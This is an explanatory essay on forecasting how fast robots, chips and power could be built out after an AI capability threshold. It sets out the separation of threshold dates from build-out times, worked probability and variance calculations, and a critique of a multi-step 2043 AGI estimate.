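# Forecasting how fast industry can scale up after an AI capability threshold

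## What is being forecast: a threshold date and a build-out time

Forecasts of industrial scale-up after an AI advance estimate how long factories, chips, power supplies and machines would take to build once AI could run robots or do most human work. These estimates are needed because a company can copy a program onto thousands of computers within hours, but making robots requires parts and a factory that someone has to build first. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that humanoid robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks. Demand would then be close to unlimited, but the world made only roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

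A forecast of this kind combines a threshold date and a build-out time. The threshold is the AI capability that starts the build-out, and the threshold date is when that capability arrives. The build-out time runs from that date until industry reaches a stated level of production or installed capacity, called the end point. Adding the build-out time to the threshold date gives the completion date. An estimate of build-out time alone is a conditional forecast, which applies once the threshold is reached, whenever that happens.

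People often give a single date for when AI will transform industry, which makes it hard to tell whether they disagree about the threshold date or the build-out time. Suppose two forecasters both name 2040, but one expects capable robots in 2030 followed by ten years of construction, while the other expects them in 2038 followed by two years of construction. A breakthrough in robot control next year should make the second forecaster's date much earlier but hardly change the first's. News that gearbox makers can double their output in six months should have a large effect on the first forecaster's date and little on the second's.

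Someone who accepts an early threshold date can still reject a fast build-out, as the 2023 written dialogue *AI Timelines* illustrates. In it, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues discussed when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs (the threshold) and when energy use by humanity or its descendants would reach a thousand times its present level (the build-out). For the jobs, Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Ege Erdil's 40. Erdil had a further objection on energy use, which was a general distrust of arguments that lead to wild conclusions. He applied it most strongly to a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 or 20 years, and less strongly to remote jobs.

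In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, deliberately separates the threshold date from the build-out time. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He treats its arrival date as unknown, perhaps 2030 or perhaps 2050, and works out what would follow if it arrived today. He estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years. Readers who expect AGI to be decades away can still use that estimate.

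The build-out time depends partly on the threshold date, because industry will probably be larger if the threshold comes later. On current trends, Denain and Rivière expect humanoid production to reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, roughly twelve times the 2025 figure, and a build-out that began then would start from that higher base. A calculation of the completion date has to account for this link and for the full range of opinion about each quantity.

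### Which capability starts the clock

Forecasters have used three main thresholds: AI that can do remote cognitive work, robots that can do most manual tasks, and the full automation of production. These could be reached years apart.

Forecasters define the threshold in several ways. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, sets it at AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a 50% chance of reaching it by 2034. Alexander separately forecasts what he calls the diffusion gap, the time until AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten years. This gap concerns how quickly offices adopt software, not how quickly factories produce machines. Adding the two medians to get a median completion date of 2044 would be a mistake, because the median of a sum is not always the sum of the medians.

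Build-out time also depends on whether the clock starts when a system is demonstrated in a laboratory or when it can be hired for work. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, a 2023 essay from the Am I Stronger Yet? blog, illustrates the difference using cost alone. Suppose the first human-level system costs $1,000 an hour to run, and better chips and algorithms cut the cost tenfold every two years. The system is a curiosity at first and reaches $1 an hour six years later. A forecaster who counts from the demonstration will report a build-out time six years longer than one who counts from the $1 system, even if both predict the same events. The essay lists other obstacles, including reliability, robot bodies and chip supply, and recommends that forecasters map the rollout instead of giving a date.

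Binder thinks an AI that reaches the cognitive threshold will also reach the manual one. Doing every remote job already requires real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and a system with those skills could operate a machine. People have worked through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, first with radioactive material and later under water and in surgery, so the hardware can do skilled work under competent control. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* puts the manual threshold later, because robots have no equivalent of the vast body of text that language models learned from, and because engineers must test new designs in the real world, which is slow and expensive. Robot hands are a particular weakness. The Shadow dexterous hand, among the most advanced on the market, carries 4 kg, while an average man can lift 20 kg in each hand. A hand from the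 Chinese manufacturer Unitree has 94 sensors, compared with around 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand.

A reader of that article replied that a sufficiently capable AI would pilot existing robots, as human operators learn to do within hours. This seems right for any task that a person can already do by remote control. But better piloting would not give robots the grip and touch they lack, so the argument supports an early start for some physical work, but not for most of it. Forecasters disagree about how long the rest would take.

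The third candidate, full automation, raises a different difficulty because reaching it requires part of the build-out. In January 2026, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence as AI systems, together with the chips, power supplies and robots that sustain them, that could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Her opponent in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, believes it may never happen. The milestone requires robots already working throughout the chip and power industries, so a forecaster who uses it as the threshold date and then adds years for building those robots counts those years twice.

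Cotra later split full automation into three grades, also in Planned Obsolescence, based on what would happen to a sector's output if its human workers vanished. Farming today would produce nothing, because tractors still need drivers. A sector reaches adequacy when machines alone could produce anything at all. It reaches parity when removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people, and supremacy when output would rise without the people. She applies the grades both to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole chain of chips, chip plants and power stations. She warns that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

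Every build-out figure therefore has to be stated with the threshold it starts from. Binder's four years for electricity start when AI can do human cognitive work, and include the time to make the first large wave of robots. Denain and Rivière start from the point when robots are capable. If capable software arrived in 2030 and capable robots in 2033, a four-year build-out would end in 2034 if it started with the software and in 2037 if it started with the robots.

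### Making a threshold observable

A threshold of "most manual tasks" is hard to check. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) offers a way to check it by defining 14 concrete tasks in industry, the household and navigation, and placing each on a five-step readiness scale.

| Step | What it requires | A task on that step in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task; core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings | Assembling IKEA furniture |
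| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC case |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt |
| Pilot deployment | Robots work in the real world within a limited area or scope | Delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots work commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality | Picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility |

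The task definitions are strict enough to resolve disputes over whether a robot has met them. In the furniture task, a robot must assemble a furniture model it has not trained on, take no more than four times as long as an average person, and produce something sound enough for normal use. In the closest attempt, at Berkeley, a robot positioned one type of plank while a person drove the screws. Warehouse picking requires better than 99% reliability with objects ranging from books to bags of sweets, and commercial machines meet this standard.

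A forecaster can use such a scale to make a vague threshold testable, for instance by requiring that at least 12 of the 14 tasks be at "validated in lab" or higher. Seven tasks met that standard in February 2026. The choice of step matters as much as the number of tasks. "Validated in lab" is the highest step that describes capability alone. The two steps above it require robots already in service, so a threshold set at either one would include the start of the build-out.

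Rivière and Denain rate each task on the scale by whichever robot does it best, so fourteen specialised machines could pass all fourteen tasks while no single robot could do most manual work. They found that few demonstrations show transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without retraining. A threshold meant to trigger nearly unlimited demand for general-purpose robots should include a test of transfer. The OECD's broader scale, still in beta, describes levels of AI ability in nine domains, including manipulation and robotic intelligence, and compares them with human skills.

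High test scores are weaker evidence of a capability threshold than they seem. OpenAI spent heavily and enlisted hundreds of experts to build GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many jobs. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but AI's economic effects were still muted at the time, as Epoch AI pointed out in an essay on job automation. A forecaster who had used expert-level performance on GDPval as the threshold would have started counting the build-out time too early.

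### End points and measures of speed

The end point of the build-out needs to be defined as carefully as the start. In October 2026, Tesla began making its humanoid robot, Optimus, in Fremont, California, in space formerly used for electric cars. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) gives Elon Musk's target as 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. Customer shipments could begin in 2027, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* reports that Musk also concedes the robots struggle to do varied tasks on their own.

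If the end point is the first factory open, the build-out time for humanoids is negative, because Tesla opened its line before anyone crossed the threshold of general manual work. Building ahead of the threshold is anticipatory investment. If the end point is a million units a year, or about Tesla's target of 20,000 a week, the build-out has barely begun, since the whole world made fewer than 20,000 humanoids in 2025.

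Robots produced per year and the total number in use are also different end points. Billions of people do physical work. At a steady ten million robots a year, building one billion would take a century, so production could reach that rate soon after the threshold and people could still do most physical work long afterwards, unless production kept growing. Energy forecasts also have different end points. Binder's four years are for one doubling of electricity generation, whereas the thousandfold rise in energy use that Cotra and colleagues discussed is about ten doublings.

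Growth rates come in two forms, and sources switch between them. The annual multiplier is one year's production divided by the previous year's. The doubling time is how long production takes to double at its current growth rate. For an annual multiplier *m*,

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *m*

American fighter-plane production grew by a factor of 2.8 a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. At that pace, output grows 22-fold in three years. At the rate before the wartime surge, a factor of 1.25 a year, output takes a little over three years to double. Fast growth also widens the difference between an end point stated as a production rate and one stated as a year's total output. If a factory's production grows steadily by a factor of 2.8 a year and reaches a rate of one million units a year at the end of December, it has made only about 620,000 units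 since the start of January.

Denain and Rivière included fighter planes in their reference class, a set of similar past cases that a forecaster uses to predict a new one. They drew their cases from demand shocks, which are sudden large rises in what buyers will pay for a product. The other cases included wartime tanks, synthetic rubber and the drones of the war in Ukraine. Because a reference class shows how fast industry has scaled up but not what would limit robot production, they also looked for the binding constraint, the input that runs out first and so limits output.

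The part that limits robot production is the one whose annual supply, divided by the number each robot needs, is smallest. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which are gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for turning force. One humanoid design needs six, which caps production at 500,000 robots a year even if no other industry buys any reducers. Cameras, at 7 billion a year, are far from being the limit. Once reducer makers expand, another part becomes the limit, so today's constraint applies only to the start of a build-out.

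Lead time, the delay between ordering a plant or machine and being able to use it, also keeps a build-out from following a smooth curve. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, companies spend much of the first year after a demand shock building capacity, so the first three years include only about two years of full-speed humanoid production.

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on a whole economy, so forecasters rely on indirect evidence: growth models, including those built on records of what industries buy from one another; engineering counts of parts and factories; construction records; wartime and emergency production; the expansion of AI chips and humanoid robots since 2022; and expert judgement. The historical records come from real factories staffed by people, whereas the growth models allow for machines that replace those workers but have not yet been tested in any economy. Few people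 work on combining the historical evidence with the models. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a 2026 research note, reports a growing body of good technical work on robots but almost no one asking what it implies for the speed of an AI takeoff.

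## Combining the two stages: the probability calculation

To find the chance that a build-out is complete by a given year, a forecaster takes each year in which the threshold might arrive and estimates how likely industry is to finish in the time left. If *t* is the year in question and *a* is a possible threshold year,

P(completion by *t*) = Σ P(threshold in *a*) × P(build-out takes at most *t* − *a* years, given a threshold in *a*)

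where Σ means adding up the products for every possible *a*.

Combining the two probability distributions can give a very different result from adding their medians. Suppose a forecaster gives the threshold a 25% chance of arriving in 2028, 30% in 2030, 25% in 2033, and 20% after 2050. The build-out has a 30% chance of taking 3 years, a 40% chance of taking 5 years, and a 30% chance of taking 10 years. The median threshold date is 2030 and the median build-out time is 5 years, which add up to 2035, but the chance of completion by 2035 is well below one half.

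| Threshold | Chance | Years left until 2035 | Chance that the build-out fits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 7 | 70% | 17.5% |
| 2030 | 30% | 5 | 70% | 21% |
| 2033 | 25% | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| After 2050 | 20% | None | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 38.5% |

The median completion date in this example is 2038. Both distributions have a tail of late outcomes, and a late outcome from either one is enough to push completion past 2035.

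The mean completion date always equals the mean threshold date plus the mean build-out time. But means are awkward to use here because someone has to choose a date to represent the 20% probability assigned to "after 2050". Changing that date from 2060 to 2100 moves the mean by eight years, and if part of the 20% represents "never", the mean does not exist. Stating the probability of completion by a given year avoids this problem.

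The same forecaster's estimate should change a great deal in response to news about AI, even without new information about factories. If the threshold arrives in 2028, the chance of completion by 2035 rises from 38.5% to 70%. If 2030 passes without it, the chance falls to zero, because even the fastest build-out starting in 2033 would end in 2036.

### When the build-out depends on the threshold date

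The example so far uses the same build-out times for every threshold year. Suppose instead that industry grows enough by 2033 that a build-out starting then takes either 2 or 4 years, with equal probability. Half of the 2033 cases now finish by 2035, which raises the total by 12.5 percentage points to 51%, even though the threshold forecast is unchanged.

If the threshold comes later, the build-out starts from a larger base, which can offset much of the delay. Suppose robot production doubles every 9 months before the threshold and every 6 months after it. Delaying the threshold by a year allows 12/9, or one and a third, extra doublings before it. Those doublings would have taken 8 months after the threshold, so the build-out is 8 months shorter and finishes only 4 months later, or 1 − 6/9 of a year.

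We can check the calculation using Denain and Rivière's projection of about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 and a target of 10 million a year.

| Threshold | Production rate at the threshold | Build-out time | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 200,000 a year | 34 months | October 2030 |
| End of 2028 | 504,000 a year | 26 months | February 2031 |
| End of 2029 | 1.27 million a year | 18 months | June 2031 |
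| End of 2030 | 3.2 million a year | 10 months | October 2031 |

A three-year delay in the threshold pushes back the date when the world makes 10 million robots a year by only one year. Two forecasters who disagree by three years about when robots become capable could therefore agree closely on that production date.

This result depends on fast growth before the threshold, and for humanoids that growth may not last. Denain and Rivière say the current trend is probably anomalous, since most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms has been doubling about every eight years, and they estimate that a demand shock could shorten this to between 10 and 16 months. For arms, a year's delay in the threshold would therefore delay completion by 10 or 11 months, because production would grow little during that year.

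Lead times matter less to this argument than one might expect. Suppose production keeps growing at its old rate for nine months after the threshold while companies build new factories. Completion then comes three months later than it would with no lead time, whatever the threshold date, so a year's delay in the threshold still delays completion by four months.

The spread of possible completion dates also depends on the link between the stages. Variance is a measure of spread, and covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise together (positive) or in opposite directions (negative). For any threshold date *A* and build-out time *B*,

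Var(*A* + *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) + 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

Suppose the threshold date has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 3 years. Each year of delay shortens the build-out by eight months, as in the robot example, and independent uncertainty about construction has a standard deviation of 1 year. The variance is 9 for the threshold date and 5 for the length of the build-out, and their covariance is −6. The completion date therefore has a variance of 9 + 5 − 2 × 6 = 2, and a standard deviation of about 1.4 years. Leaving out the covariance would give 3.7 years.

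There are also reasons to expect the opposite sign. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson modelled how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. His simulations gave a median of about 3 years, with one run in ten below 0.8 years and one in ten above 12.5. He found that takeoff tends to be faster if AGI is easier to develop. One reason is that the computing power still needed after the 20% mark cannot exceed the total needed for AGI, so it must be small if the total is small. The other is that an early AGI project would be using only a small share of the world's AI chips, and could speed up by taking a larger share.

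In Davidson's model, an early start and a quick second stage have a common cause. His second stage is cognitive, but something similar could hold for factories, because if AI learns robot control easily, it probably also learns production engineering easily. If that effect outweighed the base effect and the correlation in the example above were +0.6, the standard deviation of the completion date would be 4.7 years instead of 1.4. The sign of the covariance therefore matters more here than quite large changes in the uncertainty about construction.

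One way to account for such links is to simulate both stages together, drawing one set of assumptions for each run and using it for both. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this for software milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. Simulating the stages together makes a model more complex. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which uses 8. One of the 33 determines whether the length of task that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and changing it alone can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. When the first stage is this uncertain, a precise estimate of build-out time does little to narrow the completion date unless the base effect is strong.

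### Supposing a threshold and learning that one has arrived

A forecaster can interpret the question "How long would the build-out take if the threshold came in 2027?" in two ways. One is to suppose that the threshold comes in 2027 and leave every other belief about the world unchanged. The other is to imagine learning that it came in 2027, which would also be evidence that AI is progressing faster than expected.

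Supposing that the threshold arrives in 2027 and learning that it did can lead to very different forecasts. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI progress is fast and a 75% chance that it is slow. The chance that the threshold arrives in 2027 is 24% in the fast world and 2% in the slow one. The chance that a build-out takes at most three years is 60% in the fast world, where better AI helps to design and run the factories, and 20% in the slow one. Someone who merely supposes a 2027 threshold keeps the original odds and gets a 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30% chance of a build-out within three years. Someone who learns that the threshold arrived in 2027 should raise the probability of the fast world to 80%, because 0.25 × 24% is four times 0.75 × 2%. The chance of a build-out within three years is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%.

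The last term in the two-stage formula is the chance of a quick build-out given that the threshold arrives in year *a*, along with everything that tends to accompany such an arrival. Many published build-out estimates leave out some of those accompanying changes. Denain and Rivière, for example, assume that ordinary human engineers and managers keep running the factories. This is a sensible way to isolate the industrial question, but if an early threshold would probably bring AI that can manage a supply chain, their estimate is too slow to use in the formula without adjustment. The base effect works in the opposite direction, because industry would be smaller if the threshold came surprisingly early.

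Forecasts can depend on other conditions that people leave out when they repeat the forecast. The AI Futures Project states that its 2026 timelines are conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible. To get an unconditional probability, a reader also needs a forecast for a world in which governments or companies slow development, and has to weight the two forecasts by how likely each world is.

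### Capacity built before the threshold

Anticipatory investment gives companies something to sell on the day the threshold arrives. It shortens the build-out time and can make it negative, as with Tesla's first humanoid factory. In the robot example, production growing at its pre-threshold rate would reach 10 million a year in March 2032. If the threshold came at the end of 2032, the build-out time would be minus nine months.

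The formula can handle negative values only if the sum includes threshold years later than *t*. In the invented example, the 20% of cases with a threshold after 2050 added nothing to the probability of completion by 2035. If there were a 10% chance in those cases that investors would pay for the full target by 2035 because they mistakenly believed the threshold was near, the total would rise by 2 percentage points to 40.5%.

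Negative or very short build-out times can be misleading about how fast industry can build. Suppose a company has been building plants for four years when the threshold arrives, and the plants open two months later. The build-out time is two months, but construction took just over four years. To apply this case to a surprise threshold, a forecaster would have to count from the start of construction.

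How much companies build ahead depends on when they expect the threshold, which may not be when it comes. Plants will be ready if it comes on schedule, but if it surprises everyone, there will be little spare capacity and the build-out will be long. If it comes years late, companies may have kept building, or their lenders may have lost patience and sold the machinery. This weakens the rule that later thresholds start from a larger base. The 9-month doubling in the robot example partly reflects companies' bets on future ability, and it would probably slow if the robots kept disappointing their buyers.

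### A ten-step estimate for 2043

Some forecasters divide the path to completion into many more steps. The best-known attempt is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which answered a question from an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less and is already deployed at scale, so they are forecasting a completion date. They list five things that must happen by 2043 and five kinds of disruption that must not prevent them, and estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have gone well.

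| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them in quantity | 60% |
| Industry massively scales up production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
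| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The ten chances multiply to 0.4%. The first five alone come to about 1%.

The 46% for chips and power is the step closest to a pure build-out forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached it by averaging over a wide range of possible computing needs. They were cautious partly because chipmaking equipment is hard to make. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Am I Stronger Yet?, the Dutch company ASML had built only about 150 of its most advanced lithography machines by late 2022, each the size of a bus, and had a backlog of years. Raising the 46% to 100% would lift the final figure only to 0.9%. The 16% for running costs lowers the final figure far more, and it rests on a high estimate of how much computation a brain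 performs.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the most damaging objection in the forum discussion that followed. He argued that the paper treats many of the steps as separate hurdles, even though strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, better algorithms need fewer chips, and a very capable AI could use existing robot bodies, while a weak one would need excellent ones. He compared the method to estimating the probability that the sum of five normally distributed numbers is above its mean by requiring each number to be above its own mean, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2.

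Even a two-stage forecast can go wrong in this way. In the invented example, someone might assume that completion by 2038 requires a threshold by 2033 and a build-out of at most five years, and multiply 80% by 70% to get 56%. The true figure is 63.5%, because that calculation leaves out the 7.5% chance that the threshold comes in 2028 and a slow, ten-year build-out still finishes on time. Each further step that a forecaster treats as pass-or-fail excludes more cases like these.

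Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, so each figure already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Without that assumption, their forecast for chip production would have been "much, much lower" than 46%. This answers other readers' complaint that the steps are correlated, but Christiano pointed out that it doesn't answer his. Careful conditioning gives the right probability that every step succeeds, but the steps may not all be necessary.

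Other readers raised what the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A person can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen, by listing enough stages and forgetting that there may be several ways past each. One commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* thought it premature to call this a fallacy, because Yudkowsky had argued from two examples. One was a forecast that Donald Trump would not win the 2016 Republican nomination, and the other was about cryonics, where the outcome is still unknown. Businesses use the same method to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and it works fairly well. I think this comparison supports the method less than it seems to, because a customer has to pass through every page before buying, and the business has data on each one.

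It is also hard to fully imagine a world in which the earlier steps have already happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the risk of a severe depression over twenty years at about 10%, close to the historical rate, and assumed that about half of such depressions would delay transformative AGI past 2043. A commenter objected that a world close to cheap, general automation would be much less prone to depressions than the historical record suggests. Another questioned the 30% risk from war, which was based largely on Taiwan's central place in chipmaking. Taiwan should matter less if the world has already scaled up chip production massively, as the fifth step assumes. Sanders called this a great criticism and said their figure might be too closely tied to where chips are made today.

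The same commenter noticed that the list contains five disruptions that could slow progress and none that could speed it up. He proposed three "rerailments": an international race, an expensive early superintelligence that supplies the missing science, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of putting the world back on track for 2043 raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%, and giving each 1% raises it to around 3%. These figures are as rough as any in the paper, and he granted that a world decades behind schedule would be hard to get back on track. Sanders agreed that adding such scenarios was very reasonable.

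Unlike the two-stage formula, the ten steps have no variable for the date. Each step gives the probability that something happens by 2043, but the chance of scaling up chips depends heavily on whether the algorithms arrive in 2028 or 2041. In the invented example, the chance of completion by 2035 is 48% given a threshold at any time up to then, but it is 70% if the threshold comes in 2028 and zero if it comes in 2033. Sanders was aware of the problem and wrote that an AGI developed in 2038 would leave only a few years to train it for nearly every human task. When a reader asked about 2053, Sanders guessed about 3%, because ten more years would be a huge advantage for building chip plants, improving algorithms and gathering training data. The paper gives 41% for 2100.

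A disagreement about feedback underlay the arguments about method. Christiano thought that automating research and development would radically shorten the time to AGI and was among the most important considerations in any such forecast. Sanders agreed that AI would speed up progress but expected the acceleration to continue existing trends until AI was close to transformative. He argued that a forecaster cannot count on an AGI to build the chip plants needed to train it. He is right about the order of events, but as a commenter replied, weaker systems that arrive earlier can still help build the plants. How much they help with physical construction, as opposed to research, is an open question.

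Several of the inputs have changed since 2023, mostly toward the critics' view. GPT-5.2's match with industry experts on GDPval makes the 60% for algorithms look low, at least for office work. METR's forecast of 99% automation of AI research in about 2032 would leave eleven years of AI-driven research before the 2043 deadline. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* cites Epoch AI data showing that global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months. Three more years at that pace would multiply it by about 35. This is limited evidence about how fast chip plants can be built, because computing capacity also grows when designers improve their chips or manufacturers switch existing production lines to AI. The input for robots has changed least, despite Tesla's new production line.

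If the three steps on algorithms, learning and running costs were now certain, multiplying the paper's other probabilities would give about 10%. By the paper's own reasoning, this is probably too low, because those probabilities assume that any success would come late and leave little slack. An estimate below 1% no longer looks defensible. Whether the right number is 15% or 60% depends largely on how long it takes to build out robots, chips and power.

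### Scoring conditional forecasts

Christiano said that a good track record for this kind of calculation would outweigh his objections to it, and he asked how Sanders had done in forecasting tournaments. Sanders said he would not put too much weight on his tournament record. The questions had mostly been about science and technology over months or years, such as the best efficiency of a new type of solar cell by a given date. None of his examples was a long chain of conditional steps.

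Ordinary AI forecasts have a short track record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey predictions with what happened. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy in predicting a year of benchmark scores therefore does not show whose threshold date to trust, and it is even weaker evidence of who can predict how fast industry will scale up afterwards.

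Build-out forecasts are harder to score, because a conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition comes true. AI has not yet crossed the threshold of general manual work, so every estimate of the build-out that would follow is untested. Even if the condition comes true, the test may be unfair, because a forecaster who supposed a 2027 threshold and changed no other assumptions will be scored against a world in which AI progress really was that fast. In the example with fast and slow worlds, a forecaster who did this perfectly would give a three-year build-out a 30% chance, but would see one 52% of the time.

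Forecasters could collect evidence sooner by asking conditional questions about nearer events. For example, they could ask how much world output of precision gearboxes will grow within 18 months if orders for humanoid robots triple in 2027. Such conditions will sometimes be met, and the results would show whether people who study supply chains can predict how quickly those chains respond.

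## Whole-economy estimates: doubling times, learning curves and adjustment costs

One way to estimate build-out time is to treat all machinery as a single stock and calculate how long it would take to produce its own value in new machinery. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar did this in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. The title refers to very rapid growth in physical production once automated factories and robots can build more of themselves.

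Davidson and Hadshar expect industry to scale up in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, who might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that it can follow their work. Robots then replace the workers, and networks of factories make the parts for more factories. In the last stage, the machines become very small, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. For example, some bacteria double in hours, while rats take about six weeks.

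The first stage requires only cognitive AI, so it could start before capable robots exist. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it would produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. They multiply a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs, and round the result down. The first two factors come from studies of how much productivity varies among workers and among firms. In mostly manual jobs, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. A firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm.

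The factor for office workers is the least convincing. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so moving every office worker into a factory would not double the number of manual workers. Without that factor the gain is sixfold, which may still be too high for heavy industry, where good advice cannot make a furnace run faster than its design allows. Some critics thought the estimate was too low because the best workers might be many times better than average, but most studies of manual work have not found such extreme differences.

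### The first doubling of robots

Davidson and Hadshar then estimate how long robots would take to double in number if AI could control them as well as people control their bodies and physical technology were otherwise the same as today. They make one estimate based on factories and another based on wages.

The factory estimate uses figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Forethought's text mistakenly gives these figures in billions, which does not affect the ratio.) If they had made only new factories and machines, they would have needed about 2.1 years (5.4 / 2.6) to match the capital they started with.

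Strictly, this is a payback time. If new machines went straight to work making more machines, the stock would grow by 48% a year and double in 1.4 years. But machines take time to build, and they wear out. For a yearly return *r*, a construction delay of *L* years and a yearly rate of wear *d*, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *r* e^(−*gL*) − *d*

With a one-year delay and no wear, the doubling time is 2.0 years. Wear of 6.5% a year, a typical figure in growth models, raises it to 2.4 years. Critics are therefore right that the simple ratio leaves out repair and replacement, but including them adds only about four months.

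Davidson and Hadshar make several corrections of their own. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which they consider a small problem because companies in a hurry have built very ambitious ones in less. The ratio also ignores human labour, which makes up roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. They expect robots to cost less than people, and think running factories day and night will more than make up the difference. The gain from longer operating hours is doubtful for chip plants and steelworks, which already run around the clock. The largest correction is for AI management, which they think could shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, to between six months and a year.

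The wage estimate starts from an American manual worker who earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, under expert direction, do twice as much work per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

That is too fast, because the $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory. Companies usually spread the cost of a factory over many years of production. If they normally spread it over ten years but robots have to double in one, each robot must carry ten times the usual factory cost. Suppose factory costs are a share *s* of the robot's price, and the robots double every *D* years. The robots then break even when

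240,000 × *D* = 100,000 × (1 − *s* + 10*s* / *D*)

The doubling time is 1.1 years if factories account for 20% of the price, about 1.5 years if they account for half, and 2.0 years if they account for all of it. Davidson and Hadshar also estimate one to two years, using a looser argument. They add that doubling in five months would require building factories in weeks, at enormous extra cost.

They then halve the result, assuming that half the cost of making a robot pays for human thinking that AI could do cheaply. In the break-even formula, halving the cost shortens the doubling time by only about 30%, because faster growth makes the factories more expensive per robot. The result is still roughly a year, with a range of 0.7 to 1.4 years.

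Both estimates come to about a year, but much of the reduction from two years depends on an assumption, without direct evidence, about how much AI managers would help. Davidson and Hadshar's main text gives a total "on the order of a year", but their appendix ends with a few years. For comparison, they note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high, while the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The first doublings might be faster because people would still be helping and companies could convert existing plants.

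### How learning curves speed up growth

If technology stayed the same, a number of robots that doubled in one year would keep doubling every year. But manufacturers usually get better with practice, and a learning curve describes the regular fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

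How quickly this happens depends on how many doublings of production it takes to halve the cost. In the studies that Davidson and Hadshar collected, it takes 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals and 2 to 10 for energy. The figure for the whole economy is about 3, but that study counted doublings of research spending rather than output. Using that figure for robots means assuming that total research on robots doubles whenever the robot population does. Davidson and Hadshar guess 1 to 5 for robots.

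Suppose robots start by doubling once a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings.

| Doublings so far | Robots, compared with the start | Time for each of the last three doublings | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 12 months | 3 years |
| 6 | 64 times | 6 months | 4.5 years |
| 9 | 512 times | 3 months | 5.25 years |
| 12 | 4,096 times | 6.5 weeks | 5.6 years |
| 15 | 32,768 times | 23 days | 5.8 years |

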